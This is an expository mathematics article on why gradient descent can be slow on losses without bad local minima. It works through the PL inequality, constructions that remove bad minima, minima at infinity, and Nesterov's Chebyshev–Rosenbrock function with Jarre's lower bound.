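# Why a loss without bad local minima can still be slow to minimise by gradient descent

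## What a landscape theorem claims and what a convergence theorem claims

Training a machine-learning model means choosing its parameters, often millions of numbers, to make a loss small. The loss measures how badly the model fits its data for a given choice of parameters. For most models, nobody can solve for the best parameters directly. The usual method is gradient descent, which goes back to Cauchy in 1847. It starts from random parameters and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. Because it uses only the slope at the current point, it might settle in a shallow valley when the loss has deeper ones elsewhere. People have worried about this in neural networks for decades, but large networks mostly train well.

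For a number of losses, theorists have proved that every local minimum is a global one. This is a popular explanation for why training is quick, but it describes only the shape of the loss, while speed also depends on the algorithm and its starting point. Golikov (2020), in *Notes on Deep Learning Theory*, lists two separate hypotheses about neural networks: that all local minima are global, and that gradient descent is very likely to reach a global minimum quickly. "Neither of the two hypotheses are stronger than the other", Golikov writes. Gradient descent may be slow even if all minima are global, and it may succeed with high probability even if there are a few bad minima that it rarely reaches. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, argue that the gap between having no bad minima and being quick to minimise can be very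 wide for a class of models called tree tensor networks.

### Steps, slopes and stationary points

Write x for the list of parameters, d for their number (the dimension) and f(x) for the loss. The gradient ∇f(x) is the vector of partial derivatives. It points in the direction of steepest increase, and its length ‖∇f(x)‖ is the slope in that direction. One step of gradient descent is

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − η∇f(xₖ),

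where the positive number η is the step size, or learning rate. With a very small η progress is slow. With too large an η the iterates (the successive points x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on) overshoot and can diverge. Letting η shrink to zero turns the recursion into a differential equation, dx/dt = −∇f(x), whose solution is the gradient flow. A run of k steps of size η covers roughly a stretch kη of flow time. The flow is often easier to solve by hand, and *Lectures on optimization* (2026) takes it up before gradient descent itself.

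A point is a local minimum if no nearby point has a lower loss, and a global minimum if no point anywhere has a lower loss. A bad local minimum is a local minimum that is not global. Subtracting a constant from a loss f doesn't change its gradients or the location of its minima, so we assume throughout that the global minimum value is 0. Then f(x) is also the error remaining at x.

Every local minimum of a smooth loss is a stationary point, meaning a point where the gradient is zero, but some stationary points are not local minima. A stationary point is a strict saddle if the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, has a negative eigenvalue there, so that the loss curves downward in some direction. This definition includes most local maxima. A flat saddle is a stationary point that is not a local minimum even though its Hessian has no negative eigenvalue. Ma (2021), in *Why Do Local Methods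 Solve Nonconvex Problems?*, gives the example x₁² + x₂³. At the origin the gradient is zero and the Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and 0, but a small move towards negative x₂ lowers the loss because of the cubic term.

### The two statements in full

A landscape theorem has this form:

> For every loss f in a given class, every local minimum x of f satisfies f(x) = 0.

Stronger landscape theorems add a condition on saddles. Wang, Díaz and Jiang (2026), in *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization*, call a landscape "benign" if every local minimum is global and every other stationary point is a strict saddle. *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (2026) calls a landscape "partially benign" if only one of these two conditions holds.

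A landscape theorem includes no algorithm, starting point or number of steps. Any probability in it refers to the data, because the loss depends on a random sample. Sampling can change the landscape considerably. Wang and colleagues study robust phase retrieval, the problem of recovering a signal from measurements that have lost their sign or phase. The loss averaged over infinitely many measurements is benign, but the loss on a finite sample has bad local minima with a probability that stays above a fixed positive number however large the sample grows.

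A convergence theorem needs more ingredients:

> Let f be any loss in a given class, ε > 0 any error and δ > 0 any failure probability. If gradient descent with step size η starts at a point x₀ drawn from the starting distribution P, then with probability at least 1 − δ the loss is at most ε after T steps, where T is an explicit function of ε, δ and the dimension d.

"Fast" usually means that T grows no faster than a polynomial in d and 1/ε. Some theorems give a stronger bound of about log(1/ε) steps, called a linear rate, where the error shrinks by a constant factor per step. Others are weaker and hold only for one fixed δ. Some measure the error as a distance to the minimiser instead of a loss.

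An intermediate statement is that gradient descent converges to a global minimum from almost every start. This specifies an algorithm and a starting distribution but no number of steps T, so it is compatible with any waiting time. *Gradient Descent with Random Initialization* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2018) studies a loss for which there are results of all these kinds. The task is to recover a vector x of n unknowns from m squared measurements yᵢ = (aᵢ·x)², and the loss is the average of [(aᵢ·x)² − yᵢ]², up to a constant factor. Earlier work had shown that with random Gaussian aᵢ and m of order n log³n, there are no bad local minima and all saddles are strict, which implied convergence from almost every start. At that point, as Chen and colleagues put it, "the convergence rate remains unsettled".

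Chen and colleagues prove that, with probability approaching one, gradient descent reaches accuracy ε in a number of steps of order log n + log(1/ε). The theorem assumes that the start is Gaussian with variance 1/n in each coordinate, the step size is a small constant, and m is at least n times a power of log m. In their experiments, with n up to 1,000, gradient descent took about 200 steps to reach five correct digits. The proof tracks the iterates and relies heavily on the data being Gaussian. Chen and colleagues remark that bounds based on the global geometry alone are too pessimistic for a particular algorithm such as gradient descent.

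### From "no bad local minima" to "fast"

Sun, Li and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks*, split the final error of a training run in a way that shows how much a landscape theorem covers. Let x_T be the point where the run stops and x_∞ the point it would approach if it went on forever. With the minimum at 0,

f(x_T) = [f(x_T) − f(x_∞)] + f(x_∞).

The bracketed term is the "non-convergence error", which comes from stopping after finitely many steps. The last term is the "infinite-time error". If x_∞ is a local minimum and all local minima are global, the infinite-time error is zero, but the non-convergence error can still be almost the whole loss.

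Even in infinite time, the iterates converge to a global minimum only if their limit x_∞ exists and is a local minimum. On some losses without bad local minima, the iterates diverge to infinity while the loss levels out above its minimum. If they converge, the limit is a stationary point, but it may be a saddle. Convergence to a strict saddle has probability zero under a random start and a small enough step size, though Weissmann (2026), in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, points out that the theorem does not give the time needed to leave a saddle's neighbourhood.

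The same guarantee does not hold for flat saddles. Adding two terms to Ma's example gives x₁² + x₂³ + ¾x₂⁴ + ¼, whose slope along x₂ is 3x₂²(1 + x₂). Its only stationary points are the global minimum at (0, −1) and the flat saddle at the origin, so it has no bad local minimum. Yet gradient flow from any start with x₂ > 0, which is half the plane, converges to the origin, where the loss is ¼ rather than the minimum of 0.

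Even if none of this happens and the iterates approach a global minimum, they can take impractically long to get there. Estimating the time requires a quantitative relation between the slope and the loss.

### What the slope guarantees

The standard assumption is that the gradient cannot change too abruptly: for some constant L, ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y. From it follows the descent lemma,

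f(x + v) ≤ f(x) + v·∇f(x) + (L/2)‖v‖².

Weissmann proves it by following the loss along the segment from x to x + v. A fraction t of the way along, the loss has derivative v·∇f(x + tv) with respect to t, which exceeds v·∇f(x) by at most Lt‖v‖². Integrating over t from 0 to 1 gives the factor L/2.

Now let v be a gradient step, −η∇f(xₖ). The lemma becomes

f(xₖ₊₁) ≤ f(xₖ) − η(1 − Lη/2)‖∇f(xₖ)‖²,

so the loss cannot rise as long as η < 2/L. With η = 1/L each step lowers it by at least ‖∇f(xₖ)‖²/(2L). Over T steps these drops add up to at most f(x₀), because the loss never goes below 0. The smallest squared gradient among the first T iterates is therefore at most 2Lf(x₀)/T, and a gradient of length ε or less turns up within about 2Lf(x₀)/ε² steps.

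The dimension d does not appear in this bound. Jin, Netrapalli and colleagues (2019), in *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning*, stress how important this is when d is in the millions. (They omit the factor 2, which makes their version of the bound slightly too strong to be true.) Abbaszadehpeivasti, de Klerk and Zamani (2021), in *The exact worst-case convergence rate of the gradient method*, found that after T steps of size 1/L the smallest squared gradient, including the one at the last iterate, is at most 4Lf(x₀)/(3T + 2). They also constructed a function that attains this bound. It has one variable and a single stationary point, its global minimum. The iterates move down a long ramp in equal steps because the slope is the same at each of them. The worst case for this bound therefore occurs even on a loss with none of the bad stationary points that landscape theorems rule out.

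A small gradient does not imply a small loss. The gradient is small near a global minimum, but also near a saddle, near a bad local minimum, and on a plateau far from any stationary point. A basic landscape theorem rules out bad local minima, but it only describes points where the gradient is exactly zero. A finite run of gradient descent yields only an approximate stationary point, where the gradient norm is, say, 0.001, and the theorem does not apply there.

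The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality closes this gap by assumption. It requires, for some μ > 0 and every x,

½‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ μf(x).

Wherever the loss is above its minimum there must now be a slope, and a steeper one the higher the loss. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, derive the rate in two lines. A step of size 1/L lowers the loss by at least ‖∇f(xₖ)‖²/(2L), which by the PL inequality is at least (μ/L)f(xₖ). Hence f(xₖ₊₁) ≤ (1 − μ/L)f(xₖ), and after T steps

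f(x_T) ≤ (1 − μ/L)ᵀ f(x₀).

This is a convergence theorem with a linear rate, valid from every starting point. The ratio L/μ is the condition number, and the theorem guarantees that f falls by a factor of about 2.7 every L/μ steps. For the flow, the same argument gives f(x(t)) ≤ exp(−2μt)f(x₀), as in *Geometric Functional Inequalities for Markov Processes* (2026). Both Ma and *Some remarks on gradient dominance and LQR policy optimization* (2025) leave out the ½, so their constant is twice μ.

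The loss need not be convex (a function is convex if every chord lies on or above its graph). Karimi and colleagues give the example of x² + 3 sin²x, which is not convex but satisfies the inequality with μ = 1/32. Its second derivative never exceeds 8, so the condition number is at most 256, and gradient descent is guaranteed to reduce the loss by a factor of 1,000 within 1,765 steps.

PL is restrictive because it makes every stationary point a global minimum. A loss with even one saddle violates it. Ma notes that this already excludes matrix factorisation, and Karimi and colleagues say the same of typical deep networks. Proofs for such models can at best use PL on part of the space, and must then show that the iterates stay there. Weaker conditions, the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz inequalities, put another function of the loss on the right-hand side. If that function is f to the power 3/2, the error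 of gradient flow falls like 1/t², which is a sublinear rate. The loss x⁴/4 has exactly this rate, and *Geometric Functional Inequalities for Markov Processes* describes a physical model at its critical temperature where PL fails but the inequality with power 3/2 still holds.

For losses with saddles, Ma replaces PL with a quantitative strict-saddle condition. Every point must have a gradient of length at least α, a Hessian eigenvalue of −β or lower, or a local minimum within distance γ. Then stochastic gradient descent, which uses noisy estimates of the gradient, finds a local minimum up to error ε in time polynomial in d, 1/α, 1/β, 1/γ and 1/ε. If all local minima are global, this also bounds the time to find a global minimum up to error ε. The bound depends on the constants in the condition, and Ma warns that forgetting the condition "may lead to misleadingly strong statements".

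### Three small losses

The first example is the quadratic f(x, y) = (x² + μy²)/2 with μ = 10⁻⁶, which is convex, has one stationary point, and satisfies PL with this μ. Here L = 1, so gradient descent with step size 1/L = 1 sends x to 0 in the first step. Each step multiplies y by 1 − 10⁻⁶, so shrinking y a thousandfold takes about ln(1000)/10⁻⁶, or 6.9 million, steps. The best constant step size only halves this count, because x diverges for step sizes above 2.

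Whether this run is slow depends on the error one cares about. From (1, 1) the loss drops from about 0.5 to 0.0000005 in a single step, while the distance to the minimum stays close to 1 for hundreds of thousands of steps. The point can lag even further behind the loss on other functions. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) cites Nesterov's result that on some smooth convex functions gradient descent approaches the minimiser arbitrarily slowly. For the quadratic, a change of units removes the slowness. With z = √μ·y the loss is (x² + z²)/2, a round bowl, and one step of size 1 reaches the minimum. The two versions have the same minima, so every landscape theorem of the basic form applies equally to both, even though gradient descent behaves differently on them.

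The second loss is f(x) = 1 − exp(−‖x‖²/2) in d dimensions, which is nearly flat far from the origin. It is an increasing function of the round bowl ‖x‖²/2, so the minimum again stays in the same place, and the origin is the only stationary point. The gradient is x·exp(−‖x‖²/2). Under gradient flow, the squared distance s = ‖x‖² obeys ds/dt = −2s·exp(−s/2), so the time to go from s = d to s = 1 is the integral of exp(s/2)/(2s) from 1 to d, which is roughly exp(d/2)/d for large d.

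A standard Gaussian draw gives a starting point with ‖x‖² ≈ d. For ‖x‖² = d = 100, the time is about 5 × 10¹⁹, and since L = 1, gradient descent with unit steps needs about that many steps. At the start, the slope is about 2 × 10⁻²¹ and the loss is 1 to twenty-one decimal places. The bound on the smallest gradient holds here but is useless, because the starting point already passes as an approximate stationary point under any tolerance a computer would use.

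This landscape has no saddle to slow the descent and is benign in the sense of Wang and colleagues, but the quantitative version of that property fails. On the ball ‖x‖² ≤ d, Ma's condition forces α or β to be exponentially small in d, unless γ is as large as the ball's radius, and a time polynomial in 1/α is then exponential in d. The PL inequality fails on the whole space for every μ. If each coordinate of the starting point instead has variance 1/d, then ‖x‖² is about 1, the flow begins inside the well, and the error shrinks at a linear rate whatever the dimension.

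The third loss has a bad local minimum, but training usually succeeds. In one dimension, let f(x) be the smaller of x²/2 and 0.49 + (x − 1)²/2, and let the starting point x₀ be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. The two parabolas cross at x = 0.99. The global minimum is to the left of the crossing, at x = 0. The bad local minimum is to the right, at x = 1, where the loss is 0.49, and its well covers 1% of the starting interval. (The kink at the crossing doesn't matter, because it can be rounded off with an arbitrarily small effect on the percentages.) With step size ½, gradient descent from any start on the left halves its distance to 0 at each step and reaches a loss of one in a million within 10 steps. This gives a convergence theorem that holds with probability 0.99, even though no landscape theorem applies to this loss.

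Running gradient descent for longer does not help from the remaining 1% of starts, because with a small step size it cannot leave a well like this one. Fresh random starts do help, because three independent starts all fail with probability one in a million. Sun and colleagues call this an avoidance argument, in which most starts never meet the bad region, and distinguish it from an escape argument, in which almost every start gets out of it. They think avoidance is the more promising route for neural networks.

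The 1% chance of failure is harmless only because d = 1. If the loss is instead a sum of d independent copies, one for each coordinate, a run reaches the global minimum only if every coordinate starts on the good side, which has probability 0.99 to the power d. This probability is 37% for d = 100 and about 0.004% for d = 1,000, where reaching the global minimum would take about 23,000 restarts on average. A typical run in 1,000 dimensions still reduces the loss from about 167 to about 5, so whether it has failed depends on the ε in the theorem.

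## Any loss can be rewritten so that it has no bad local minima

It is possible to remove the bad well from the last example without rescuing any of the starts that end in it. Sohl-Dickstein and Kawaguchi (2019), in *Eliminating All Bad Local Minima from Loss Landscapes*, give a recipe that works for every loss whose global minimum is zero. Write θ for the original parameters and L(θ) for the original loss. The new loss has two more parameters, the scalars a and b, and a fixed constant λ > 0:

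F(θ, a, b) = L(θ)·[1 + (a·exp(b) − 1)²] + λa².

Training now adjusts θ, a and b together. The bracket is at least 1, so F is never below L, and F is zero exactly where L(θ) = 0 and a = 0.

### Why every stationary point is a global minimum

At a stationary point of F the slopes in a and b are both zero. They are

∂F/∂a = 2L(θ)(a·exp(b) − 1)·exp(b) + 2λa,

∂F/∂b = 2L(θ)(a·exp(b) − 1)·a·exp(b).

Multiplying the first slope by a and subtracting the second cancels the terms containing L and leaves 2λa². Both slopes are zero at a stationary point, so a = 0. The first slope then becomes −2L(θ)·exp(b), which must also be zero. Since exp(b) is positive for finite b, L(θ) = 0, and the stationary point is a global minimum of both L and F.

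The proof never uses the slope in θ, so it works however many bad local minima L has. Saddles and maxima of L don't become stationary points of F either. F therefore has no saddles, and its landscape is benign in the sense of Wang and colleagues. The only requirement is that the minimum value of L is known and can be shifted to zero. If the minimum is 0.1 instead, the same calculation shows that F has no stationary points.

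### Where gradient flow goes instead

The gradient of F with respect to θ is ∇L(θ) multiplied by the bracket. Under gradient flow, θ therefore follows the same curve as it would on L, only faster, and approaches a global minimum from the same starting values. In the one-dimensional example with two wells, the flow on F still fails from the same 1% of starting values.

To see what happens on a failed run, put θ at a bad local minimum with L = 1 and start from a = b = 0, where F = 2. The slope in θ is zero, so θ never moves. With u = a·exp(b), the other two parameters obey

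da/dt = 2(1 − u)·exp(b) − 2λa,  db/dt = 2(1 − u)u.

The combination from the proof now gives d(b − a²/2)/dt = 2λa², so b − a²/2 never decreases. Since λa² is at most F, a stays bounded. If b were bounded too, the flow would come arbitrarily close to a stationary point with L = 1. No such point exists, so b − a²/2, and therefore b, grows without bound.

The growth is very slow. Once b is large, a quickly settles near the value at which da/dt would vanish for the current b. There 1 − u is about λ·exp(−2b) and a is about exp(−b). Hence db/dt ≈ 2λ·exp(−2b), which means that exp(2b) grows at the constant rate 4λ, and

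b ≈ ½ log(4λt),  a ≈ 1/√(4λt),  F ≈ 1 + 1/(4t).

The scalar a rises briefly and then shrinks towards zero, while the loss tends to 1. For λ = 1, b reaches 5 at about t = 5,500 and 10 at about t = 120 million. By then the gradient has length about 1/(2t), so the run appears to have converged.

Gradient descent with a fixed step size η cannot follow this path all the way. The curvature of F in the a direction is 2·exp(2b) + 2λ, which grows roughly like 8λt. A fixed step overshoots once this curvature exceeds 2/η, which happens when b is near ½ log(1/η). For λ = 1 and η = 0.01, b reaches this value of about 2.3 after somewhat under 3,000 steps, when the loss is about 1.01. Then u starts to jump back and forth across 1. Each step changes b by −2ηv(1 + v), where v = u − 1. When v alternates in sign, the linear terms nearly cancel, so the average change is about −2ηv². The oscillation therefore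 lowers b until the curvature is back under the limit.

*Convergence Rates for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2025) proves a similar effect for least-squares problems with more parameters than necessary. In one regime the iterates oscillate until the largest curvature drops below 2/η, and then converge to a global minimum. On F the valley floor still slopes towards larger b, so b should slowly increase again and hover near the limit, but in either case θ stays where it was.

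### The added neuron

The recipe simplifies earlier theorems about neural networks. In *Adding One Neuron Can Eliminate All Bad Local Minima*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2018) studied binary classification. They took a network with output f(x; θ) for an input x, added one exponential neuron a·exp(w·x + b) to the output, and added λa²/2 to the loss. For certain smooth hinge losses, and data that the original network can classify correctly, they proved that every local minimum of the new loss is global. At these minima a = 0, so the extra neuron adds nothing to the output, and θ also minimises the original loss. The theorem makes no assumption about the network's size or architecture.

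Kawaguchi and Kaelbling (2020), in *Elimination of All Bad Local Minima in Deep Learning*, extended this to networks with several outputs, with one exponential neuron for each. Their theorem covers any differentiable convex loss on the outputs, such as squared error or cross-entropy, and any dataset. The first half of the proof is the cancellation above, which again gives a = 0. Once a = 0, changing w and b has no effect on the loss, so all points with slightly different w and b are local minima too, and the slope in a must vanish at every one of them. For a single output this means

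Σᵢ ℓᵢ′·exp(w·xᵢ + b) = 0

for all w in a small ball, where ℓᵢ′ is the derivative of the loss on example i with respect to the network's output. If the inputs xᵢ are distinct, these exponentials are linearly independent, so every ℓᵢ′ is zero. Convexity then implies that each example is at its own lowest possible loss.

With distinct inputs, the new loss can have a local minimum only if the original network can fit every example perfectly. For example, fitting a straight line by least squares to three points that do not lie on a line gives a convex loss, which gradient descent minimises without trouble. Once the exponential neuron is added, the loss has no local minimum, and the theorem about its local minima holds because there are none.

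Kawaguchi and Kaelbling describe how their method can fail. If θ is not a global minimum of the original loss, then no finite values of the added parameters are a local minimum for that θ. A method that follows the negative gradient therefore either moves θ towards a global minimum or sends the added parameters to infinity. They recommend monitoring the norm of those parameters during training.

In one of their examples, the network outputs 2 for a single data point with target 1, so the squared-error loss is L = 1. The new loss is (1 + a·exp(w·x + b))² + λa². Setting a = −exp(−s) and b = s − w·x makes the added neuron output exactly −1, which cancels the error and leaves a loss of λ·exp(−2s). This tends to zero as s grows, but θ has not changed, so the original network still outputs 2 instead of 1. With two data points, targets 1 and −1 and outputs of 0, a similar path lowers the new loss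 from 2 only to 1. The first example is more awkward in practice, because the failure can't be seen in the training loss.

### Local minima at infinity

Sohl-Dickstein and Kawaguchi describe their recipe as turning bad local minima into minima at infinity. Josz and Li (2023), in *Certifying the absence of spurious local minima at infinity*, made this idea precise by defining local minima as sets instead of points. A closed set S is a setwise local minimum if it lies inside some open set U such that the loss anywhere in S is no higher than the loss anywhere in the rest of U. If such a set is unbounded, it is a local minimum at infinity, and it is bad if the lowest loss approached within S is above the global minimum.

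Their simplest example is x²(1 + x²)/(1 + x⁴). It is 0 at x = 0, rises to about 1.21 at x ≈ ±1.55, and then falls towards 1. Its only local minimum is the global one, but the interval from 2 to infinity is a bad local minimum at infinity. Gradient flow from x = 2 moves outwards forever, with x growing like the fourth root of 8t.

The same thing can happen with losses that nobody has tampered with. Josz and Li consider the task of completing a 2 × 2 matrix from three known entries, all equal to 1, using a product of two vectors:

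(x₁y₁ − 1)² + (x₂y₁ − 1)² + (x₂y₂ − 1)².

They solved for all stationary points and found only global minima and strict saddles. Yet in 3 of 10 runs from random points in the cube [−1, 1]⁴, with step size 0.01, gradient descent drifted towards infinity, so a theorem about escaping strict saddles does not guarantee success from almost every start. The path x₁ = t, x₂ = −1/t, y₁ = 1/t, y₂ = −t shows how this can happen. It fits the first and third entries exactly and gives the second the value −1/t², so the loss is (1 + 1/t²)², which falls towards 1 as t grows.

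Proofs about loss landscapes usually work by finding the points where the gradient is zero and checking the Hessian there. A region that slopes gently downwards forever contains no such point, so this method does not detect it.

Josz and Li prove that a loss without bad local minima has no bad setwise minima either, and so none at infinity, if every gradient-flow path stays bounded and some technical conditions hold. Losses used in practice nearly always meet the technical conditions. Roughly, a path that starts inside S cannot leave it, because the loss only falls. Since the path is bounded, it must approach a stationary point in S. The lowest stationary point in S must be a local minimum, since otherwise a path starting just below it would lead to a lower one. By assumption, this local minimum is global. Another sufficient condition is coercivity, meaning that the loss goes to infinity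 in every direction.

A loss can decrease along a sequence of points going to infinity without having a bad minimum there. *Revisiting Landscape Analysis in Deep Neural Networks* (Liang, Sun and Srikant, 2019) gives the example of (xyz − 1)², which has no bad local minimum but decreases towards 1 along the points (−1/k, √k, 1/k). Gradient flow never follows this sequence, because x² − y² is constant under gradient flow but changes along the sequence. Josz and Li prove that losses of this type have no bad minima at infinity. For some networks with special squared activations, Liang, Sun and Srikant also construct a regulariser that makes the loss coercive and ensures that every local minimum classifies all training data correctly.

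Ordinary networks do have minima at infinity, but these are not always bad. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, found long channels in which the output weights of two neurons diverge with opposite signs while their input weights become equal. Small networks trained from standard random starts entered these channels with substantial probability. As on F, the loss hardly falls along the channel while the curvature across it grows, and gradient descent with a fixed step size η stalls where the curvature reaches 2/η. But the final losses were similar to those at finite minima, and in one four-parameter example the best solution was at infinity.

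### How much the property says about training

The rewriting adds only two scalars, so if every loss without bad local minima were quick to minimise, every loss with a known minimum value would be too. That would include losses whose global minimum is NP-hard to find, and Kawaguchi and Kaelbling recall that some small neural networks have such losses. We can therefore infer little about training from the absence of bad local minima alone.

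This is not a reason to dismiss landscape theorems for unmodified losses, where nobody has added a parameter through which the minima can escape. For these losses it is often also possible to prove that the paths stay bounded, a property that F lacks. Josz (2023), in *Global convergence of the gradient method for functions definable in o-minimal structures*, shows that if gradient-flow paths are bounded and all saddles are strict, then gradient descent with a small enough constant step converges to a local minimum from almost every start in any bounded region. For the factorisation loss ‖XYᵀ − M‖², where X and Y are matrices of parameters, both conditions hold and all local minima are global, so gradient descent finds a global minimum from almost every such start.

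In Josz's theorem, the permitted step size depends on the region of starting points. Gan (2026), in *Global Stability and Loss Convergence in Matrix Factorization*, removes this dependence for losses f(XY) where f is convex with a bounded gradient, which includes cross-entropy but not squared error. Any fixed step size η below a threshold that depends only on f keeps the parameters bounded and makes the loss converge from every start. If the inner dimension of the product is large enough, all local minima are global by an earlier theorem of Laurent and von Brecht, and the loss then converges to the global minimum except from starts that lead to saddles. For a given start, Gan's bound of order 1/(η²ε²) is on the number of steps needed to reach a gradient of length ε, not a small loss.

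## A polynomial with a single stationary point and an exponentially long descent

A loss can have no saddles, no bad local minima and no minima at infinity, and still take exponentially long to descend. In 2008 the mathematician Yurii Nesterov introduced a polynomial with this property, the smooth Chebyshev–Rosenbrock function. It has n parameters and a constant ρ ≥ 1:

f(x) = ¼(x₁ − 1)² + ρ[(x₂ − 2x₁² + 1)² + (x₃ − 2x₂² + 1)² + … + (xₙ − 2xₙ₋₁² + 1)²].

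Nesterov's original has ρ = 1. Write vᵢ = xᵢ₊₁ − 2xᵢ² + 1 for the i-th term in the square brackets before squaring. The slopes, which Cartis, Gould and Toint (2012), in *A note about the complexity of minimizing Nesterov's smooth Chebyshev–Rosenbrock function*, write out in full, are

∂f/∂x₁ = ½(x₁ − 1) − 8ρx₁v₁,

∂f/∂xᵢ = 2ρ(vᵢ₋₁ − 4xᵢvᵢ) for i = 2, …, n − 1,

∂f/∂xₙ = 2ρvₙ₋₁.

At a stationary point all the slopes are zero. The last one gives vₙ₋₁ = 0, the one before it gives vₙ₋₂ = 0, and so on down to v₁ = 0. When v₁ = 0, the slope in x₁ is zero only at x₁ = 1. Then v₁ = 0 gives x₂ = 1, v₂ = 0 gives x₃ = 1, and so on. The only stationary point is therefore (1, 1, …, 1), where the loss is 0.

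The loss is also coercive, because a bound on the loss bounds x₁ and every vᵢ, and hence each coordinate in turn. Descent therefore cannot escape to infinity, whereas it did in the matrix-completion example of Josz and Li. Gradient flow converges to the global minimum from every starting point, without the usual exception for those that lead to a saddle, since the loss has no saddles.

### The valley

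Suppose ρ is large. The loss is then small only where all the vᵢ are close to zero, which means close to the curve

xᵢ₊₁ = 2xᵢ² − 1 for i = 1, …, n − 1.

This curve is the floor of a narrow valley. On the floor the loss is ¼(x₁ − 1)², so it falls as x₁ increases towards 1. The usual starting point, (−1, 1, …, 1), lies on the floor and has loss 1.

The difficulty is that the other coordinates must oscillate as x₁ increases. If x₁ = cos θ, the double-angle formula gives x₂ = 2cos²θ − 1 = cos 2θ, then x₃ = cos 4θ, and finally xₙ = cos(2ⁿ⁻¹θ), which is the Chebyshev polynomial of degree 2ⁿ⁻¹ in x₁. While x₁ goes once from −1 to 1, xₙ crosses that whole interval 2ⁿ⁻¹ times. Gurbuzbalaban and Overton (2011), in *On Nesterov’s Nonsmooth Chebyshev-Rosenbrock Functions*, count 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 turning points on the way, or 511 when n = 10. The valley from the start to the minimum is therefore exponentially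 long in n, even though the two points are only 2 apart.

### Jarre's bound

An algorithm can cut corners instead of following the floor exactly, but *On Nesterov's Smooth Chebyshev-Rosenbrock Function* (Florian Jarre, 2011) proves a limit on how much this can help. From a specified starting point, any continuous path of straight segments along which the loss never rises needs at least 0.72 · 1.618ⁿ segments to reduce the loss by 75%. Cartis and colleagues give the conditions as ρ ≥ 400 and a start at (−1, 1, …, 1). The bound is 89 segments for n = 10, about 10,900 for n = 20 and about 20 billion for n = 50.

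The number 1.618 is the golden ratio, and one can see where it comes from by counting. Take ρ = 400. The loss starts at 1 and never rises, so ρvᵢ² ≤ 1, which keeps xᵢ₊₁ within 0.05 of 2xᵢ² − 1. This has three consequences:

- where xᵢ = 0, xᵢ₊₁ is at most −0.95;
- where xᵢ ≤ −0.95, xᵢ₊₁ is at least 0.755;
- where xᵢ ≥ 0.755, xᵢ₊₁ is at least 0.09.

A low sweep is a move between 0 and −0.95, in either direction, and a high sweep is a move between 0 and 0.755. During a low sweep of xᵢ, the next coordinate must move between 0.755 and −0.95, which is one high sweep and one low sweep. During a high sweep of xᵢ, the next coordinate must move between −0.95 and a positive number, which includes a low sweep.

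For the loss to fall to ¼, x₁ must get from −1 to 0, which is one low sweep. The minimum numbers of low sweeps for x₁, x₂, x₃, … are then the Fibonacci numbers 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, …, which grow by a factor of about 1.618 with each coordinate. On the exact floor the number of sweeps would double each time, so corner-cutting can reduce the growth factor from 2 to about 1.618. Since xₙ moves in only one direction along a straight segment, two low sweeps need two segments, and the path for n = 10 needs at least 55. Jarre's bound is larger by a factor of about 1.6.

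Because the argument doesn't use the gradient, it applies to any method that moves in straight steps along which the loss never rises. This includes methods that use second derivatives, and even one that follows a path planned with full knowledge of the loss's formula. Gradient descent with a step size of at most 1/L also qualifies, because the loss falls along each entire step.

Jarre shows that the Lipschitz constants of the first and second derivatives along a descent path have a bound that does not depend on n, so the difficulty does not come from bends that get sharper as n grows, either. For ρ = 400, an L of about 20,000 is enough for every n, as long as the coordinates stay between −1 and 1 and the loss is at most 1.

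### A small gradient next to the start

This seems to contradict the general bound on small gradients. With L = 20,000 and a starting loss of 1, gradient descent should reach a point where the gradient's length is at most 0.001 within 2L/0.001², or 40 billion, steps, whatever n is. But the only stationary point is at the far end of the valley, and for n = 100, by Jarre's bound, any descent path needs at least about 6 × 10²⁰ segments just to reduce the loss to ¼.

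Cartis and colleagues faced the same puzzle with adaptive regularisation with cubics, which approximately minimises a cubic model of the loss at each step. The method reaches a point where the gradient has length at most ε within on the order of 1/ε^(3/2) steps. They couldn't prove that the iterates stay out of a distant part of the region with loss at most 1, where coordinates can grow doubly exponentially with n, so they had to assume it. In their experiments, xₙ never exceeded 1.

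They resolved the contradiction by inferring that, since the method must find a small gradient soon but cannot reach the minimum soon, there must be points with a small gradient away from the minimum. To find them, they ran the method from (−1, 1, …, 1) for n up to 20 and recorded the smallest gradient among the first 50 iterates. It shrank exponentially with n and occurred within about 0.025 of the start.

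We can find such a point by hand. Near the start, set every slope except the last to zero. The slope in x₁ gives v₁ ≈ 1/(8ρ), and each of the following ones gives vᵢ ≈ vᵢ₋₁/4. Cartis and colleagues describe the same approximately geometric decrease. The one remaining slope is

∂f/∂xₙ = 2ρvₙ₋₁ ≈ 1/4ⁿ⁻¹.

For ρ = 400 and xₙ = 1, solving for the coordinates gives a point less than 0.0001 from the start, with a loss of about 0.99996. The gradient there has length about 4 × 10⁻⁶ for n = 10, 4 × 10⁻¹² for n = 20 and 3 × 10⁻³⁰ for n = 50.

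The descent is this slow because, near the start, the valley floor runs almost parallel to the xₙ axis, while the loss on the floor depends only on x₁. When x₁ changes by a small amount along the floor, x₂ changes by four times as much, x₃ by sixteen times as much, and xₙ by 4ⁿ⁻¹ times as much. The loss therefore falls by only about 1/4ⁿ⁻¹ per unit of distance travelled.

Gradient descent with step size 1/20,000 quickly reaches this nearly flat stretch. The curvature across the valley is between about 7,200 and 20,000, so the gradient component in that direction shrinks by at least 36% per step. For n = 20, the gradient falls to its value on the valley floor after about 60 steps. Progress along the floor is then slow. Even for n = 10, bringing x₁₀ from 1 to 0 takes roughly 5 billion steps, and this is only half of the first of its 512 crossings. Jarre's bound of 89 segments is far lower because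 it applies to segments as long as the valley can contain, whereas the length of a gradient step is proportional to the slope.

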